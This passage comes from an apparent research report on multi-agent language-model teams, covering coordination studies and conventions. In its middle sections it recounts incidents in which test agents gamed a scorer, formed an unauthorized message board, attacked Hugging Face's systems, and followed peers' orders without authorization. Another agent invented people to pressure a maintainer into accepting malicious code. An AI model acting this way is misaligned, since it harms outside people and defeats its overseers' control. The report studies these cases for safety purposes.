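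Some tasks force agents to combine what they know, and there even strong models lose accuracy. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the loss with 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, none of them trained for the experiment. The tax is

tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with part of the puzzle each

In the maze puzzle, for example, each agent sees only some of the cells, and the two must agree on a route by exchanging messages. Most of the puzzles are easy for one agent that sees everything, so teams fail mostly because they coordinate poorly. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial answers.

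| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. The middle column shows that one agent could merge two partial views with little loss. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when the views belonged to different agents.

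In one failed maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent wrote out a combined map that showed a wall in one cell. It then proposed a route through that cell and ended the conversation in the same message, before its partner could object.

Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt, telling agents to give a source for each claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo their partner's reasoning before accepting it. Together these instructions recovered about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Conversations also took fewer turns, so the improvement didn't come from talking for longer. Training might recover more, but the researchers didn't try it.

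The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, and stronger models lost less. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents did slightly better than one agent alone. Newer models may therefore lose less from working together. The experiment also doesn't test most of what teams are good for, because one agent could have handled each puzzle alone.

### Learning to work together without new weights

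Prompted teams can also practise. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built teams that revise a set of written strategies while every model's weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the Conductor's weights.

Their mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The team attempted 15 competition problems, and o3-mini read the transcripts, looked for what had gone wrong and rewrote the instructions. It could change which agents took part in each phase, their roles and the number of rounds. If a new strategy solved the original problem, the team tried it on five others. The researchers' software then picked ten complementary strategies, which stayed fixed after that. In one, each agent checks a specific step in another agent's reasoning, and the team reworks any calculation that depended on a faulty step.

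For each new problem, the team holds ten conversations, one for each strategy, and o3-mini chooses the solution with the best written support. The team averaged 66.7% across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member alone.

More than half of that 18-point gap disappears when compute is matched. When o3-mini played every role in every strategy by itself, with about the same total budget as the team, it averaged 58.7%. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies averaged 56.0%. The remaining advantage therefore seems to depend on having different models that catch one another's mistakes. On one problem that all three of the team's models had answered wrongly alone, o3-mini found the right method but miscounted some prime numbers, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result.

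The team also beat the 59.0% average of an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever any member found it alone. Some of the team's correct answers must therefore have come from the discussion or from the extra attempts. Ten conversations give more chances than three separate answers, so this comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how much the learning itself contributed. The team's starting strategy, a short debate followed by a vote, averaged 54.1%, but the team ran it once per problem instead of ten times.

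A second team, working on knowledge and logic questions, gained much less. It averaged 72.8%, while a single agent with matched compute averaged 72.1% and did better on one of the three benchmarks. At least one of the team's ten conversations reached the right answer on 87.9% of the questions, so the team often produced the right answer but selected a wrong one.

Pappu and colleagues argue that teams gain most where correct reasoning is easy to recognize. To measure how easy it is to recognize, they showed ten models from outside the teams pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Ranking the eight benchmarks by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the team improved on its strongest member, with a correlation of 0.90.

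The idea is plausible, since a good argument can't change the outcome if nobody notices it is good. The measurement is weaker than the correlation suggests. Guessing would score 50%, and the judges scored between 51% and 56% on six of the eight benchmarks. On another they scored 42%, so they preferred the wrong solutions more often than the right ones. The judges were mostly small or old models, and stronger ones might rank the benchmarks differently.

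*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that other self-organizing teams, made up of equals without learned strategies, did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member on machine-learning benchmarks. The agents tended to average their opinions instead of deferring to the agent that knew most. Averaging also protected the teams when the researchers told one agent to sabotage them.

Training can target this problem directly. *MAESTRO* (a training method, not the study of failure judgments mentioned earlier) has three agents propose solutions and trains only the central agent that chooses among them. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, this raised scores by about 2 to 5 points over the same team with prompts alone. Training the central agent to imitate examples helped less, and it slightly lowered the score on AIME problems.

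### Averages hide consistency

All these figures are averages, which don't measure reliability by themselves. Under the earlier requirement of five successes in a row, a team that averages 96% would pass between 82% and 96% of tasks, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. For a team that averages 57%, the range is 6% to 57%.

Zhao and colleagues' trained teams reached 96% or more on the puzzles, so they must be fairly consistent if those scores hold up over repeated runs. The rise from 36.6% to 57.0% on AIME 2024 does not imply similar consistency. A prompted team that always solved the same 36.6% of problems would be more consistent than a trained team with a 57% chance on each. The test also has only 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to about six of them.

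Researchers seldom report the figures needed to compare the reliability of trained and prompted teams. Zhao and colleagues tested each team with randomness turned off and gave a single score. Pappu and colleagues averaged three runs but didn't report how much the runs differed. Sun and colleagues ran each combination of model and puzzle type 50 times, but each run used a newly generated puzzle, so the results can't show how often a pair would solve the same puzzle twice.

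Training adds another source of variation, because two training runs with the same settings can produce different teams. Zeng and colleagues trained each team once and reported its best checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the first 300 steps. Some teams with separate weights got worse after their peak as their outputs became more random. A developer who trained for longer without regular testing could end up with a less reliable team than the one Zeng and colleagues reported.

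### Where training improves reliability

The case for joint training is strongest when agents have different jobs, one must use another's unfamiliar output, and a program can check the result. In Plan-Path, the practice and test grids also came from the same generator, so the team was tested on the kind of task it had practised. When agents do similar work, training one well and copying it is simpler and may work just as well. When the base model is already skilled, better tools or prompts may help as much as further training.

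No study described here uses the same models and budget to compare a jointly trained team with one that learned written strategies. Such a comparison would test the effect of changing the weights more fairly than a comparison with unoptimized prompts.

Nearly all of these tests have answers that software can check, such as a number, a valid route or a program that passes its tests. Much paid work can't be checked this way. Sun and colleagues point out that applying their measures to tasks like shared code editing would require human labels or a purpose-built checker. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement. On open-ended work, developers would have to train on an imperfect substitute, such as another model's ratings, and a team that learned to earn high ratings more consistently might be no more reliable for its users.

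## Coordination that appears where nobody set it up

The teams described so far had builders who chose the members and, in most cases, measured the result. In July 2026, a much larger team formed without a builder during an OpenAI test of what individual agents could do. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate or tested how they would behave as a group.

### How separate test runs became a team

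In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in parallel. Each had its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and OpenAI had not turned on the features that let agents message one another. It had also turned off some of the safeguards used in its products, to measure the models' full ability.

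The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, and agents could leave traces there for others to see. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a short note asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers gained access to parts of its production systems. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran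 on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents were trying to pass tasks that they couldn't solve. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. So they tried to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

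### How the agents organized themselves

The agents divided the work among themselves. Some looked for software flaws, others searched for login credentials, and others concentrated on coordination. About ten hours after the first note, an agent arrived with the same task as the note's author and a much larger budget. The author sent it a file of unfinished research. The newcomer, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI has redacted, then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

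While it was active, PHASEONE sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of the work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. It still had less control than the orchestrator in Anthropic's Research feature. Other agents sent most of the assignments, and others led the attack on Hugging Face. No harness gave PHASEONE any authority, and agents chose to do what it asked.

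The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. Each shared resource could have an owner, and agents used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared from a shared store and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up what the group had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied.

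Claude Code's harness gives its teams mailboxes and task locks, but these agents had to invent their own. The first personal mailbox never received a message. Another agent reinvented the idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and others copied it. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages in all. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

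Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached. Still, by July 13 the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

### Sacrifices, quarrels and refusals

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make it fail its task. PHASEONE assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One volunteer ran a risky test and never reported back, and the others warned one another not to repeat the test. Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the information would "save hundreds".

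The agents often gave up less in these sacrifices than it might seem. Agents that had already seen their flag expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, concluded that its own chances might be near zero, and wrote "Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Still, many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. The investigators noticed no free-riding, whereas in the jointly trained pair the calculating agent stopped contributing.

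The agents also got in one another's way. One complained that another agent's automatic updates were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. Another found that someone had changed a shared file despite its HOLD and wrote in its reasoning that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and declined. Some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Others objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had the same name on the board as the one that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

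Ethical doubts rarely stopped an agent for long. One paused because nobody had authorized it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Of 533 agents that were already on the board when the attack took off, over 90% joined it, at least briefly. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

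The message counts are more reliable than the descriptions of motives. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze them. Those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and they ran on a model that had taken part in the attack.

### Did training for teamwork cause it?

OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes unauthorized communication began when agents learned from this training that working with others helps, and generalized this to settings without the tool. This is plausible because a model uses the same weights for every task, so training on one kind of task can change its behavior on another.

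According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI searched old training transcripts and found rare cases in which agents without the collaboration tool had written notes into shared systems, usually as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began communicating in the same place. Typically, an agent might post its answer to one test question and ask for the answer to another. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

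These findings show that the habit existed before July, and the collaboration tool is a likely source. The agents on the message board also handed out assignments and reported results, much as agents with such a tool do. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model that had no multi-agent training, so it is hard to know whether the habit would have appeared anyway. It could also have come from human forums, since language models are trained on many conversations in which strangers ask for help and get it.

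The level overall rate is some evidence against the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation. If practice with the tool was teaching agents to communicate without it, unauthorized communication should have become more common during the run, though the habit may have formed in earlier training. The rise in serious cases better fits a second process, in which sharing data through an improvised channel sometimes helped an agent earn reward and training then strengthened that behavior directly. OpenAI reports that training did reinforce it, so both processes may have contributed. A developer would address the first by changing how it trains teams and the second by closing the gaps between training environments.

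Serious cases might also have risen for a simpler reason. Agents in training had been leaving messages in the package service since May 12, and OpenAI trained the research model while that earlier message board existed. As the board filled up, later agents had more to find and more partners to share it with, so the rate could have risen even if the model's weights had not changed.

The METR and Redwood investigation can't settle the question, because its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it trained the research model. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. For now, the causal claim depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

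In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) writes that OpenAI also thinks training agents as subagents taught them to defer to other agents. In training, a subagent earns reward by following instructions in other agents' messages. If every sender has the authority to give those instructions, the subagent never has to learn to check for it. The agent that accepted "GO" as authorization behaved as one would expect after such training.

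That explanation works only if OpenAI also trained the model in the subagent's role, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did. Training like Moonshot's, which covers only the orchestrator, could teach a model to hand out work, as PHASEONE did, but would give it no practice in obeying. Deference also doesn't seem to have been the usual reason for joining the attack. A model labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a direct assignment or division of labor in 25, and a wish to help the group in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

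### Other explanations

Training for teamwork might explain why agents that met one another cooperated. It doesn't explain why so many were looking for a way around their tasks in the first place, and there the evidence is better. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

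(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't mean that impossibility alone made agents 47 times as likely to misbehave. Agents probably work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board, and an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to ask for help. OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. Persistence could explain this either because agents turn to riskier methods after the ordinary ones fail, or just because a longer run gives them more chances to find the other agents.

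Reward hacking helps explain which methods the agents tried. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized probing of computer systems had increased during the training that produced the research model. One training task required a social media post to show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. An agent trained this way might treat a message board as another resource for getting a high score. Much of the work in July was an attempt to satisfy a check that the agents only imagined. They did what they expected to earn reward, which was more than the actual scorer required.

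Reward hacking explains the sacrifices less well. Ordinary training rewards an agent for its own result, so helping unrelated agents with other tasks should earn it no reward. Perhaps the agents expected help in return, or multi-agent training had taught them to value a group's success. Or they may have lost track of their original task. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

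Peer influence may have kept agents involved once they had joined. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote "peers doing it. We should continue." But the group was less persuasive than the high rate of joining suggests. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 participants were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, and a typical agent shown the same messages might have been much less willing to join.

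### What a better prompt changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the company's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) could cut this tendency more than 100-fold compared with the shorter, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as belonging to Codex, its programming product, in another.

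In the earlier notation, the change came from p while θ stayed the same. Training had made the behavior available, but the prompt and harness strongly influenced whether it appeared. This effect was much stronger than in the trained mathematics pair, where a prompt against trivial responses only partly restored the idle agent's influence. A test with one prompt can therefore be very misleading about how the same model behaves with another.

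However, the finding covers only one kind of behavior. OpenAI hasn't reported whether the production setup also stops agents from using a message board or following a stranger's orders. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The tendency also remains in the weights and could return when someone uses the model with a different prompt, as researchers routinely do.

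ExploitGym had already told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail, but many agents treated the warning as an obstacle and looked for ways to make a cheated answer pass. OpenAI's production prompts instead encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. Telling a model how to behave may work better than telling it how it will be graded, but the published results don't test this.

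A large reduction for each agent can also leave a considerable risk for a group. OpenAI hasn't published the baseline rate, so take 20% as an example. A 100-fold reduction would bring it down to 0.2%. Among 1,000 independent agents, the expected number that compromise something would fall from 200 to 2, but the chance of at least one doing so would still be

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery may be enough for all of them. In July, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

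### A smaller case with another company's model

Models from developers other than OpenAI have also cooperated across separate test runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

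Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it left behind.

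As at OpenAI, the task was hard, the agents were persistent, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible without going out of bounds. But AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. Unlike at OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not forbidden them to use it against real people. The cooperation was also far smaller, with no sign of a large group dividing up the work.

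The case would be more informative if Anthropic disclosed how it trained Mythos 5 to work with other agents. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably used training similar to OpenAI's. If so, the two cases would fit the idea that such training encourages unauthorized cooperation. If Mythos 5 had no such training, agents must be able to learn to cooperate this way by some other means, perhaps because looking for help is useful on almost any difficult task. Anderson would find that more worrying, since a company couldn't prevent it by changing its multi-agent training alone.

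### Cooperation without knowing it

Both incidents were too messy to isolate a cause. In October and early November, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler situation in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. In each run, four agents had short arithmetic tasks and shared one place to save notes. The prompt described it as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

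Two of the agents each needed a result from the other. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each saved its own sum in the shared store, checked the store again, found the other's sum and submitted the right answer.

Two researchers built the experiment separately so that one could check the other's results. When the agents shared a store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but they never did when each had a private store that worked in exactly the same way. The shared store was therefore necessary. An ordinary sentence in the prompt mattered almost as much. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs when the prompt told them to "check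 your workspace again before submitting", but in only one run without those words. In the runs without them, the agents still looked at the store when they started, but usually not after their partner had written to it.

Models behaved very differently with the same prompt. In the first version of the experiment, agents read one another's entries in all 40 valid runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and in none of 50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the difference depended on whether a model saved its intermediate result. Once an agent's entry was visible to others, at least one of them nearly always read it. The prompt's wording also mattered. When the second researcher wrote new prompts for the same kind of task, GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents got the right answer in only 13.

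The store didn't show who had written an entry, so an agent could use its partner's result without realizing it had a partner. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent intended to communicate. Their result matches the first step in OpenAI's account, in which an agent saves a note for itself and another finds it. It can't explain the later steps, in which agents addressed one another by name, accepted orders and gave up their own chances. The study also doesn't test the effect of training, because the researchers compared finished models whose training differed in many unknown ways.

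### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test the effect of training, a developer could train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. Some copies would practise with a collaboration tool and others would work alone. Within each group, some would train in environments where runs could leave messages for one another by accident, and others in fully sealed ones. Of the copies that used the tool, some could train only as orchestrators and others also as subagents.

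The developer would then run all the copies on the same cybersecurity tasks in a simulation with no access to real systems. It would record whether agents leave messages for others, follow assignments that don't help with their own task, attack systems outside that task, refuse, or alert a person. Each comparison in the table changes only one condition.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
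|---|---|---|
| Generalization from multi-agent training | Trained with or without the tool, always in sealed environments | Copies that used the tool leave or answer more messages |
| Direct reinforcement of improvised channels | Trained in leaky or sealed environments, never with the tool | Copies from leaky environments share more data |
| Deference from subagent training | Trained as orchestrators only or also as subagents | Copies trained as subagents follow more unhelpful assignments |
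| Reward hacking | Trained with cheating rewarded or blocked | Copies rewarded for cheating attack more systems |
| Impossible tasks | Solvable or unsolvable versions of the same task | Agents with unsolvable versions seek more help |
| Persistence | Small or large budgets, with the board visible from the start | Agents with large budgets join at a higher rate per hour |
| Peer influence | The same technical facts in messages from peers or in an anonymous log | Agents that see messages from peers join more attacks |

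Testing the effect of a shared channel requires a separate control in which agents have private stores instead, like those in Abrahamsson and colleagues' study. The developer should also test combinations, because some causes may work only together. For example, multi-agent training might have no visible effect on agents with solvable tasks but a large effect on agents that are stuck.

Rare behavior takes many runs to measure. If 2% of one group's runs and 4% of another's included messages to other agents, the developer would need about 1,100 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to train several copies of the model with each method, since results vary between training runs. This would be extremely expensive for a leading model, so a developer would probably start with smaller models, which might not show the behavior at all.

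OpenAI could do part of this more easily if it kept copies of the weights from different points in the training run in which serious communication rose. It could put early and late versions in identical new environments, each with the same note from another agent. If the late versions still shared more data, the growth of the old message board couldn't be the reason, and the result would show that training had changed the model. It wouldn't show whether the change came from practice with the collaboration tool or from reward for improvised sharing.

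## How well a team's behavior can be predicted

A different prompt and harness sharply changed how OpenAI's agents behaved, but other changes can make a team hard to predict too. Predicting a team's behavior involves two separate questions. The first is how much the same team varies from run to run. In the earlier notation, this is how widely the score R spreads around its average, J, when θ, p and the task stay fixed. The second is whether the team's behavior holds up when something changes, such as a partner, the wording of a prompt, the model version, the number of agents or the task. A team can get the same score on every run and still behave completely differently after one of these changes.

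### Conventions that strangers don't share

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score its points, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But a second pair that trains separately will probably settle on a different lever. If the pairs then swap partners, the new partners match about one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11.

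The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Ordinary joint training avoids it, since partners who can agree on a lever do better with one that pays 1. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes what training maximizes:

joint training: J(π₁, π₂)

other-play: the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' policies, and φ is a random relabeling of whatever is interchangeable, in this case the nine equal levers. If both agents favor lever 3, the relabeling moves one agent's choice to a random lever among the nine, so their average payoff is only 1/9. The relabeling doesn't move the 0.9 lever. The method requires someone to specify in advance what is interchangeable. It also works only if the stranger reasons the same way, because a stranger that has settled on one of the nine will never match an agent that picks the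 0.9 lever.

A *convention* is an arbitrary habit that lets two agents coordinate if both have it. Researchers can detect mismatched conventions through *cross-play*, which pairs agents with partners they didn't train with. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is J(π_i, π_j), the score when policy i plays with policy j. If scores are much lower off the diagonal than on it, the agents do well only with their own partners.

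The best-known example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu and colleagues used a leading method of the time to train 12 agents with different random starting points and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". A training method called other-play raised the average between separately trained agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an agent trained with other-play and 9.15 with one trained without it.

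Joint training doesn't always produce this problem. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. This may be because driving offers fewer choices that are equally good but incompatible.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

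The Hanabi agents were small networks trained from scratch. Language models are trained on much of the same text, which could lead models that have never worked together to make the same choice, just as it can lead them to make the same error. In an early test, *LLM-Coordination* (2023) found that GPT-4-turbo, with only a prompt, played Hanabi well with unfamiliar partners, while a jointly trained agent failed with them, though each pairing played only three games.

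Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found much less success in games designed to expose the problem. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, or quit and earn 1 point. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or he can quit and earn 0.5. If two strangers are equally likely to read the light either way, using it to signal earns nothing on average when Bob guesses, whereas removing the wall lets him guess correctly for a net 5 points.

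In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and turned the light on to mean "cat". It wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer this code. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the "natural" meaning to be "dog". Nobody had trained these models together for the game, yet they failed in the same way as the lever players.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results with newer models. Each model was told to write a game-playing program that would work well with independently written partners. It had up to two hours to write the program, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. The model's weights didn't change. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged about 185 points over six kitchen layouts when playing with copies of themselves, and 176 with programs the same model had written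 in separate sessions. Agents from ordinary joint training averaged 171 with the partners they trained with and −17 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with methods designed for unfamiliar partners averaged no more than 16 with unfamiliar partners. Programs by different language models also worked well together.

Hayler and colleagues had mostly used older models and asked for each program in one attempt, which may explain much of the difference. Chirra and colleagues found that weaker models did worse and that revision seemed essential for consistently high scores. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and the programs also worked on two new ones. Both results count against the possibility that the models already knew the games.

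Another experiment suggests that the objective matters more than whether the weights change. When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximize the score with a copy of themselves, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners grew, especially for the more capable models. Optimizing for a familiar partner can produce arbitrary conventions in code as well as in weights.

Their Hanabi results also depend a lot on which unfamiliar partner an agent plays with. One of these partners in the table is a bot that follows a published set of human conventions.

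| Player | With itself | With separate products of the same method | With bots that learned from human games | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, ordinary joint training | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Network, joint training with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
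| Network trained to follow a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Extra randomness during training made separately trained networks almost perfectly compatible with one another, but they still scored only 4.4 with the convention-following bot. Testing them only with each other would have hidden this weakness. The last row combines the two approaches. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program based on the human conventions, and joint training then rewarded the network both for its score and for choosing the program's moves. Training can thus preserve a convention that people have written down if the objective rewards following it.

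### Wording, software and model updates

A team that relies on prompts has a similar weakness, because small changes to a prompt can change what the agents do. Hayler and colleagues gave models the same starting position 100 times. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of attempts. When they added to the prompt that its partner was an identical copy of itself, the figure fell to about 5%. GPT-5.2 became more consistent from run to run but worse at the game, because it almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

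Changes that should have been irrelevant also affected the agents' behavior. Renaming the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light" made GPT models remove the wall more often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to quit. Some agents based their code on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German. Two agents following this rule in different languages would misunderstand each other.

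A new model version can change behavior just as unexpectedly. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. Greater reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it tended to make some smaller models coordinate worse.

The harness also makes a team's behavior harder to predict. In the shared-store experiment, Abrahamsson and colleagues found that the measured behavior depended partly on the format of replies and how strictly the software parsed them. When a second researcher rebuilt the experiment, one model's rate of coordination was 28 percentage points lower.

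One remedy is to give all agents the same general principles. Hayler and colleagues told agents to avoid any signaling code that they could replace with an equivalent one. Agents then consistently removed the wall, and Grok 4.1 Fast agents failed less often in six of nine games and GPT-5.2 agents in five. But the rule made agents too cautious in games where they needed to develop a convention as they played.

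Training can teach that skill directly. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that none of the off-the-shelf models tested developed shorter shared expressions over repeated rounds with a partner. After training, models did, and their messages became more consistent. These models learned to form a convention with whichever partner they had, so they depended less on a particular partner than the lever players did.

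### When a prompt makes a group easier to forecast

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested whether a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the sum can keep swinging past the target, so some have to adjust differently from others.

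Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". A stability measure captured how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error:

stability = I(three agents' guesses now; group's error next round) / H(group's error)

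I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the guesses provide about the error, and H is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the error. For example, if the next sum is equally likely to be too high or too low, H is 1 bit. Stability is then 1 if the direction of the error can be predicted with certainty from the guesses, and 0 if the guesses provide no information about it. Riedl took the median over all sets of three agents and corrected for chance.

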